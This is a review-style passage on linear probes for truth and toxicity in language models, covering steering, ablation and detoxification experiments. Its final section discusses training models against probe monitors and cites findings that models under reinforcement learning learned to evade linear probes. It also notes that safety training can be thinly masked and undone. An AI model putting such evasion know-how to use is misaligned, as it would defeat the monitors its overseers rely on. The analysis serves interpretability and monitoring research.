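In the undated essay *Truth is not a direction*, Abel Jansma argues that no probe could capture truth completely. The argument adapts Alfred Tarski's proof that a sufficiently expressive language can't contain its own definition of truth. For example, a truth probe must misclassify the sentence "The truth probe's score for this sentence evaluates to FALSE." If the probe outputs FALSE, the sentence is true, and if it outputs TRUE, the sentence is false.

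Scores between 0 and 1 help only partly. "This sentence is not true" can consistently score 0.5, because the negation of a sentence with score $x$ has score $1 - x$, and the two are equal at 0.5. But "This sentence has a truth score less than 0.5" has no consistent score. If its score is 0.5 or above, it is false and should score 0, and if its score is below 0.5, it is true and should score 1. Adding a third class for statements that are neither true nor false leads to the same problem with "The probe does not classify this sentence as true".

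Jansma tested a small probe for Qwen3.5-4B on self-referring sentences. The probe was trained on 120 statements and classified 94% of 36 others correctly. Its scores on self-referring paradoxes showed no pattern, although it classified "This sentence is written in English" correctly.

The argument is sound, but it proves less than the essay's title suggests. It doesn't use activations or directions, so it applies to every procedure that gives verdicts on English sentences, including a careful person who has to answer yes or no to "Will you answer no to this question?" Probes are still possible, but they will give wrong answers to a rare kind of sentence, and Jansma agrees that they can be useful. The argument doesn't settle whether a probe detects truth or popular belief in sentences about cities.

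### When a representation counts as a belief

A more basic objection is that a language model has no beliefs for a probe to find, because it only predicts the next word. Levinstein and Herrmann reply that this confuses a system's goal with its means. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, yet humans track the truth in some domains because it helps them survive and reproduce. Training a model to predict text might favor tracking the truth in the same way, but it need not. To continue a conspiracy theorist's essay, a model has to track what the writer would say, and the facts may not matter. Levinstein and Herrmann therefore treat whether language models have beliefs as an empirical question.

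To make the question testable, the same two researchers set out four standards in their later paper. A representation can meet each standard to varying degrees.

The first standard is accuracy, meaning that the representation should usually be right about things the model has had every chance to learn. Herrmann and Levinstein chose to require true beliefs because truth is easier to check and because true beliefs would explain why models perform well. They had considered requiring only reasonable beliefs, since a model trained on bad evidence might reasonably believe falsehoods. Truth probes meet the accuracy standard for simple facts.

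A coherent probe gives a claim the same score when it is reworded, gives a claim and its negation opposite scores, and also works on claims joined by "and". Researchers can test coherence without knowing which claims are true. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but the probabilities of "even" and "odd" should add up to 1. Farquhar and colleagues' proof shows why coherence is too weak a test on its own. Probes often fail even this test. Schouten and colleagues found, for example, that random characters before a sentence can change its score.

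Uniformity requires one method of reading the representation for every subject. If the direction flips between subjects, that counts as two methods, so the probe that got 7% of "smaller than" statements right fails. Uniformity is the most debatable standard, because a model could store truth about numbers and truth about cities along different directions and use both well. Herrmann and Levinstein require it for a practical reason. They want a measure that still works in domains other than the ones used to build it, and a probe that needs new labels for each subject can't provide that.

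The last standard is that the model has to use the representation when it produces its output, as people act on what they believe. A probe's score on labelled text can't establish this, even if researchers correct it for wording, because the probe reads the activations without changing them.

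## Does the model use the information that the classifier reads?

Models use some of this information, but a classifier's accuracy is a poor measure of how much. Pushing a model's activations along a truth direction can make the model label a false statement true, but similar pushes barely change its answers to open factual questions. Pushing activations away from a toxicity direction makes a model's text less toxic but somewhat less fluent. Much of the drop in toxicity may come from making particular swear words less likely.

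### Why readable information may go unused

Later layers respond to only part of what earlier layers put into the residual stream. Suppose an activation has two numbers, both 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, but later layers respond only to the first. A probe that reads only the second number classifies every statement correctly, even though changing that number has no effect on the output.

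Researchers test for use by changing the activations during a run. In steering, they add a multiple of a direction $d$ to the activation $h$:

$$h' = h + \alpha\, d.$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the push, and a negative value reverses its direction. In ablation, researchers delete the activation's component along $d$, as in the erasure experiments, or set chosen neurons to zero. Steering tests whether changing the activation along $d$ is enough to change the output, while ablation tests whether the output depends on what was removed.

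Either effect is hard to interpret without a control direction, usually a random direction of the same length. A strong enough push in any direction moves the activations outside their usual range and makes the output worse. If steering along a truth direction lowers accuracy by 12 points and steering along a random one lowers it by 10, only 2 points can be attributed to the truth direction itself. A control can also test a rival explanation, for example by using a direction for how probable a text is.

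### Making a model accept false statements

Marks and Tegmark steered two sizes of LLaMA-2 on statements about Spanish words. Each prompt gave two labelled examples, then a new statement followed by "This statement is:". They measured the probability of "TRUE" minus the probability of "FALSE". They added a probe's direction to the activations at the end of each false statement, where patching had located the relevant information, and subtracted it for true statements. They scaled the direction so that adding it would change the probe's score for the average false statement to its score for the average true one.

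Their measure of success is the normalised indirect effect. For false statements it is

$$\frac{PD^-_* - PD^-}{PD^+ - PD^-},$$

where $PD^+$ and $PD^-$ are the average probability differences for true and false statements without steering, and $PD^-_*$ is the average for false statements with it. If true statements average 0.6, false ones −0.8, and steered false ones 0.25, the effect is 1.05/1.4 = 0.75. An effect of 0 means that steering did nothing, and 1 means that the model called false statements true as confidently as it did genuine ones.

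| Probe trained on | Type of probe | 13B model, false to true | 13B model, true to false | 70B model, false to true | 70B model, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| City statements | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| City statements | Difference of means | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| City statements and their negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
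| City statements and their negations | Difference of means | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| "Larger than" | Difference of means | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 1.01 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Difference of means | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
| Probable and improbable text | Difference of means | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

None of the training sets contained Spanish vocabulary, so the effects carried over to a new topic. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the difference-of-means directions had far more effect than the logistic-regression ones, although both types of probe classified the Spanish statements about equally well. In the 70-billion-parameter model, both types of direction shifted the model almost completely from "true" to "false". The difference-of-means directions still had more effect in shifting it from "false" to "true", but by a smaller margin.

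Part of the gap may come from the rule for the length of the push. Suppose true statements average (3,6) and false ones (2,2), as in the earlier worked example. The difference-of-means push is (1,4), which moves the average false statement exactly onto the average true one. The logistic-regression direction was (−1,2), so the rule gives a push of (−1.4, 2.8), which moves the average false statement to (0.6, 4.8). That point gets the same probe score as the average true statement, but its first number has moved from 2 to 0.6, away from the true average of 3. The push is also shorter, at 3.1 instead of 4.1, and it gets shorter the more the two directions differ.

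The same reasoning limits what the difference-of-means result proves, because pushing the activations in that direction shifts every feature that differs on average between the true and false training statements, whether or not the feature is truth.

The last row of the table comes closest to a control direction. Marks and Tegmark derived it from non-factual text whose final token was either the model's most likely continuation or its 100th most likely. This probe classified truth worse than chance on some datasets, yet steering along its direction worked surprisingly well. In the larger model, it turned false into true more effectively than the direction from city statements did. They suggest this is because probability and truth are strongly correlated (0.95) in the Spanish statements. Repeating the test on negated Spanish statements, where the correlation is −0.89, would help separate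 the effects of truth and probability.

In the number comparisons, too, higher accuracy did not mean a larger effect. Adding "smaller than" statements to the training data made the probe more accurate on Spanish statements, but in the 13-billion-parameter model it cut the effect of steering from 0.71 to 0.26.

### Silencing truth neurons

Li and colleagues ablated their truth neurons by setting them to zero. As a control, they ablated the same number of randomly chosen neurons. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

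| Model | Neurons silenced | TruthfulQA, intact | TruthfulQA, random neurons silenced | TruthfulQA, truth neurons silenced | MMLU, intact | MMLU, truth neurons silenced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 35 | 65.7 | 65.9 | 58.6 | 62.1 | 62.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 114 | 55.6 | 55.5 | 49.9 | 51.9 | 44.5 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 655 | 50.8 | 51.4 | 49.4 | 50.8 | 28.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37 | 62.2 | 62.1 | 43.3 | 61.3 | 53.9 |
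| Mistral-Nemo (12B) | 181 | 58.1 | 58.5 | 50.0 | 45.2 | 44.7 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 75 | 61.9 | 61.9 | 49.4 | 58.7 | 55.7 |

Silencing random neurons changed accuracy by less than one point, so the chosen neurons matter for this test. Silencing the chosen neurons also lowered the accuracy of all six models on a two-option version of TriviaQA, a dataset that Li and colleagues did not use to find them. The drops ranged from 0.6 to 11 points.

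The neurons' role is less clear. Four of the six models ended within one point of 50% on these two-option questions, the score a model would get if it always answered "A" because it could no longer compare two options. Llama-3.1-8B fell well below 50%, so it either came to prefer wrong answers or sometimes gave no valid answer. OLMo-2-7B, which had by far the most neurons silenced, fell almost to 25% on MMLU, the score expected from guessing on its four-option questions. Li and colleagues found that silencing too many neurons impaired the models' ability to follow instructions, and this may have happened here.

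Random neurons are also a weak control, because the typical neuron has little effect on anything. A stricter control would be neurons that strongly influence which letter the model picks but not whether that letter is right.

### Testing the next word

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad test this without having the model judge whether a statement is true. They steer at the last token before a statement's ending, such as the "in" of "The city of Riga is in", and measure how the log-probabilities of the correct ending and a random ending with the same number of tokens change. Steering that damages the model in general should affect both endings, while steering that carries information about truth should favour the correct one.

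They push in both directions along the probe and fit the four resulting changes with a difference-in-differences model:

$$\Delta = \beta_0 + \beta_1[\text{correct}] + \beta_2[\text{positive push}] + \beta_3[\text{correct}][\text{positive push}] + \varepsilon.$$

Each bracket is 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise, and $\varepsilon$ is the leftover error. $\beta_3$ is the effect specific to correct endings. The figures below are invented.

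| Ending | Change after a negative push | Change after a positive push | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct ("Latvia") | −0.5 | +0.9 | 1.4 |
| Random | −0.1 | +0.3 | 0.4 |

Here $\beta_3$ is 1.4 − 0.4 = 1.0. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad divide its absolute value by the standard deviation of the leftover errors, so a standard deviation of 2.5 would give a normalised effect of 0.4. They call this the "normalised interaction effect" (NIE). Marks and Tegmark use the same abbreviation for their indirect effect, but the two numbers are not comparable.

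At the strongest push, the "true" direction from the three-way probe had an effect of 0.439, pooled over 16 models and three datasets. The effect was 0.411 for the truth-and-polarity probe of Bürger and colleagues and 0.155 for the difference-of-means probe, with the support vector machine between those two. The effects grew with the strength of the push, as expected if the direction matters.

The low score for difference of means is puzzling. Its direction should nearly coincide with the general truth direction of Bürger and colleagues when a dataset has equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements, and these datasets are close to balanced. The gap may come from differences in how the layer and steering strength were chosen for each method. The low score is not evidence against Marks and Tegmark's result, since they steered at the end of complete statements and had the model judge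 whether the statements were true.

The measure may make the effects look more favourable to truth than they are, for two reasons. First, it takes the absolute value, so a push towards "true" counts equally whether it raises or lowers the probability of the correct ending, and random noise also produces a positive score. Second, it compares the correct ending with a random one. A direction that made any country name more likely after "is in" would do well on this test, so comparing "Latvia" with "Ecuador" would be more informative about truth.

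### Steering on open questions

Ying and colleagues did use plausible wrong answers. They took 1,024 factual questions with verified answers from SimpleQA and paired each correct answer $a^+$ with a wrong answer $a^-$ of the same type, such as another person's name, from a different question. Their measure is

$$\mathrm{diff}(q) = \log P(a^+ \mid q) - \log P(a^- \mid q),$$

and they recorded how much it changed when they added a direction, multiplied by −2, at layer 15 of the 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

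They tested 14 domain-specific directions and one general direction, all from the repeated-removal procedure. The domain-specific directions raised the measure by 0.05 on average, and the general one lowered it by 0.07. These effects are small. An increase of 0.05 multiplies the ratio between the two probabilities by $e^{0.05}$, or about 1.05. If the correct answer was 20 times as likely as the wrong one, it becomes 21 times as likely.

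The effect also depended on how confident the model already was. For the tenth of questions on which the model most strongly favoured the correct answer, the domain-specific directions added about 0.10 and the general direction subtracted about 0.11. Where the model had favoured the wrong answer, steering did almost nothing. The helpful directions made the wrong answer less likely but left the probability of the correct one unchanged, so they did not help the model produce facts it would otherwise get wrong. Ying and colleagues describe the effects as modest. Comparing these directions with random ones of the same length would help show whether a change of 0.05 is meaningful.

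### Why a good detector may steer badly

Ying and colleagues' general direction separates true from false in every domain, but steering with it fails. They suggest that it may combine narrower directions, only some of which influence the output.

A sum of directions would weaken steering, because part of the push goes along directions that don't matter for the question. It would reverse the effect only if one of those directions lowered the measure. The domain-specific direction for sycophantic lying lowered it by more than the general direction did. Suppose a factual direction adds 0.05, a sycophancy direction at right angles to it subtracts 0.15, and the effects add up. A push of the same length along their sum then changes the measure by (0.05 − 0.15)/√2, or about −0.07. The 0.15 is invented, but a mixture like this could produce the observed pattern.

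Other causes are unrelated to mixing domains. A probe may read a by-product that later layers ignore, as in the example with two numbers. Logistic regression tilts its direction to improve classification, and moving activations along that direction can push them to values that ordinary text never produces. The probe may also be reading a layer after the model has already used the information.

A direction that classifies truth badly can still change a model's verdicts about truth, as Marks and Tegmark found with their direction for probable text. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad likewise found that the truth-and-polarity direction had nearly the largest effect, although it did not meet their standards for classification or transfer.

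### Steering away from toxic text

To steer away from toxicity, Yang and colleagues subtracted their probe's direction $W$ from the last layer's activation at every token:

$$x' = x - \alpha W.$$

They measured the toxicity of the text each model then wrote and the model's perplexity on Wikipedia text. Perplexity falls when a model gives higher probabilities to the words of real text, so a rise means worse language modelling. They chose $\alpha$ to limit this rise. The table compares steering with direct preference optimisation (DPO), the preference training described earlier.

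| Model | Toxicity, original | Toxicity, steered | Toxicity, after DPO | Perplexity multiplied by, steered | Perplexity multiplied by, after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.310 | 0.210 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.335 | 0.241 | 2.2 | 2.1 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.260 | 0.245 | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.350 | 0.191 | 1.6 | 1.3 |

Steering lowered toxicity in every model, but by less than DPO, and it usually reduced fluency more. Stronger steering made this trade-off worse. Raising $\alpha$ from 2 to 3 in Llama-3.1-8B lowered toxicity from 0.335 to 0.267, while perplexity rose to nearly five times its original value.

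These results are weak evidence that the models represent toxicity and use that representation. The steering is applied after the last layer, where the model only has to convert the activation into a score for each token. Apart from a final rescaling, subtracting $\alpha W$ lowers the score of token $w$ by $\alpha\, e_w \cdot W$, where $e_w$ is the token's output vector. The probes' directions lie close to the output vectors of obscene words, so steering directly makes those words less likely.

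A second experiment supports the same conclusion. Yang and colleagues edited neurons instead of the residual stream, changing the activations of 60% of them by 1% each, in whichever direction reduced their contribution to the probe. This lowered toxicity below the DPO level in all four models, to 0.098 in Mistral-7B, with little change in perplexity except in Llama-3.1-8B. Scores fell somewhat on a separate test of how well the models continue Wikipedia sentences. They then replaced the probe's direction with the average embedding of five obscene or mildly rude words minus the average embedding of five friendly ones, such as "hello" and "thanks". The same edit with this direction gave toxicity scores of 0.162 to 0.258, not far above the 0.098 to 0.200 with the probe, so ten words were enough to produce most of the edit's effect.

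### Removing a toxicity subspace

Subtracting a fixed vector changes every activation, including those of harmless text. Singh and colleagues instead remove only what an activation already has in their toxicity subspace, which they built from the gradients of toxic tokens:

$$h' = h - \beta\, V_k V_k^\top h.$$

The columns of $V_k$ are the $k$ directions that span the subspace, and $\beta$, between 0 and 1, sets how much to remove. With a single direction (0.6, 0.8) and $\beta = 1$, the activation (5, 5) has a component of 7 along that direction and becomes (0.8, −0.6). The activation (4, −3) has a component of 0, so it stays the same.

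This lowered toxicity by 38% in Mistral-7B and by 34% in a fine-tuned version of the model. On the same prompts, Yang and colleagues' steering lowered toxicity in Mistral-7B by 31%, and DPO lowered it by about 60%. Singh and colleagues also report that adding their method to two existing detoxification methods lowered toxicity by a further 8 to 20% with comparable fluency.

The method uses gradients because a probe's direction may predict toxicity without causing it. A gradient avoids this problem by measuring how the output responds to a change in the activation. But the subspace found from these gradients mostly reflects the output vectors of toxic words, so removing it lowers the probability of those words by construction. Removing it is therefore a useful edit but a poor test of whether earlier layers represent toxicity.

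### What preference training leaves in place

Preference training could reduce toxicity by erasing the vectors that promote toxic words or by using them less. Yang and colleagues found that direct preference optimization (DPO) barely changed the vectors. Each neuron's output vector had a cosine similarity of 0.99 with its original version. The neurons' activations shifted instead, by an average of between 0.7% (Llama-3.1-8B) and 17% (Mistral-7B), and the shifts were spread over all the neurons.

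To test whether these shifts explain the drop in toxicity, they copied activations from the DPO-trained model into the original. Copying the activations of all the neurons whose contribution to toxicity had fallen reproduced most or all of the drop, and in GPT-2 medium and Mistral-7B it lowered toxicity further than DPO had, to about 0.14. Copying the activations of the neurons whose contribution had risen raised toxicity above the original level in all four models, to as much as 0.853. The drop under DPO was therefore the net effect of two large, opposing sets of changes.

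Yang and colleagues infer that DPO only thinly masks a model's ability to write toxic text, and that small disruptions anywhere in the network might bring it back. There is good evidence for the first claim, because the toxic vectors remain after DPO. The second is a prediction that their experiments did not test, although it fits earlier findings they cite that light changes to a model can undo its safety training.

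### Training a model against a probe

If developers use a probe's score as a training signal, the model may learn to write the same text with activations that the probe no longer detects. Wehner and Fritz tested this on Gemma-3-1B in two ways.

The first was ordinary fine-tuning on toxic comments with a penalty added to the usual loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}} + \lambda\, p_{\text{probe}}(h).$$

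Here $p_{\text{probe}}(h)$ is the probability of toxicity that the probe assigns to the average activation, $\lambda$ was 1, and the probe stayed fixed. This method might help a developer who wants a model to learn from unfiltered text without becoming more toxic. In the second method, DPO, the model wrote five replies to each prompt, and the probe picked the least toxic as preferred and the most toxic as rejected. The baseline used a text classifier to pick the replies instead.

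Afterwards, they measured the AUROC of the probes used in training, of held-out probes, and of fresh probes trained on the finished model's activations.

| Training | Toxic replies | Probes used in training | Held-out probes | Fresh probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, no penalty | 38% | 0.974 | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| Fine-tuning, one probe | 35% | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.973 |
| Fine-tuning, ten probes | 35% | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.957 |
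| DPO, text classifier | 11% | None used | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| DPO, one probe | 14% | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| DPO, ten probes | 15% | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |

Before fine-tuning, 22% to 23% of the model's replies were toxic. Fine-tuning with a penalty based on one probe lowered that probe's AUROC from 0.974 to 0.942. A newly trained probe reached 0.973, so toxicity was still readable, along a slightly different direction. But the model also wrote only three fewer toxic replies per hundred with the penalty than without it.

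Wehner and Fritz conclude that fresh probes consistently recover high accuracy after training, but the DPO results don't support this. Fresh probes did slightly worse than held-out ones after training with one probe, and clearly worse after training with the text classifier. Detection fell furthest in the model trained without a probe, so a drop in a probe's score doesn't necessarily mean the model learned to evade probes.

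Most of these differences are too small to interpret. Wehner and Fritz used a single random seed and measured toxicity on only 100 prompts. If they scored the probes on the same replies, the standard error is about 0.05 for an AUROC near 0.93 with 14 toxic examples, and about 0.03 for one near 0.95 with 35. The fall from 0.974 to 0.942 is about one standard error.

A probe can also fail in practice while its AUROC stays high. Wehner and Fritz believe that the penalty lowered all of the probe's scores but still left toxic replies scoring above harmless ones. A monitor would then miss toxic replies until its developers refitted the threshold.

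Many directions also detect toxicity about equally well. Ten probes trained on different sets of 500 replies had an average cosine similarity of only 0.25 with one another. A penalty on one probe leaves the others largely free to vary, which may be why held-out and fresh probes kept working. Because so many directions work, any single probe's direction is unlikely to be the one the model uses.

Stronger training pressure may lead to a different outcome. Wehner and Fritz cite work by Gupta and Jenner, who trained models against probes with reinforcement learning and found that the models learned to evade ordinary linear probes. Probes that used the highest score across all tokens, or learned how much weight to give each token, were harder to evade.
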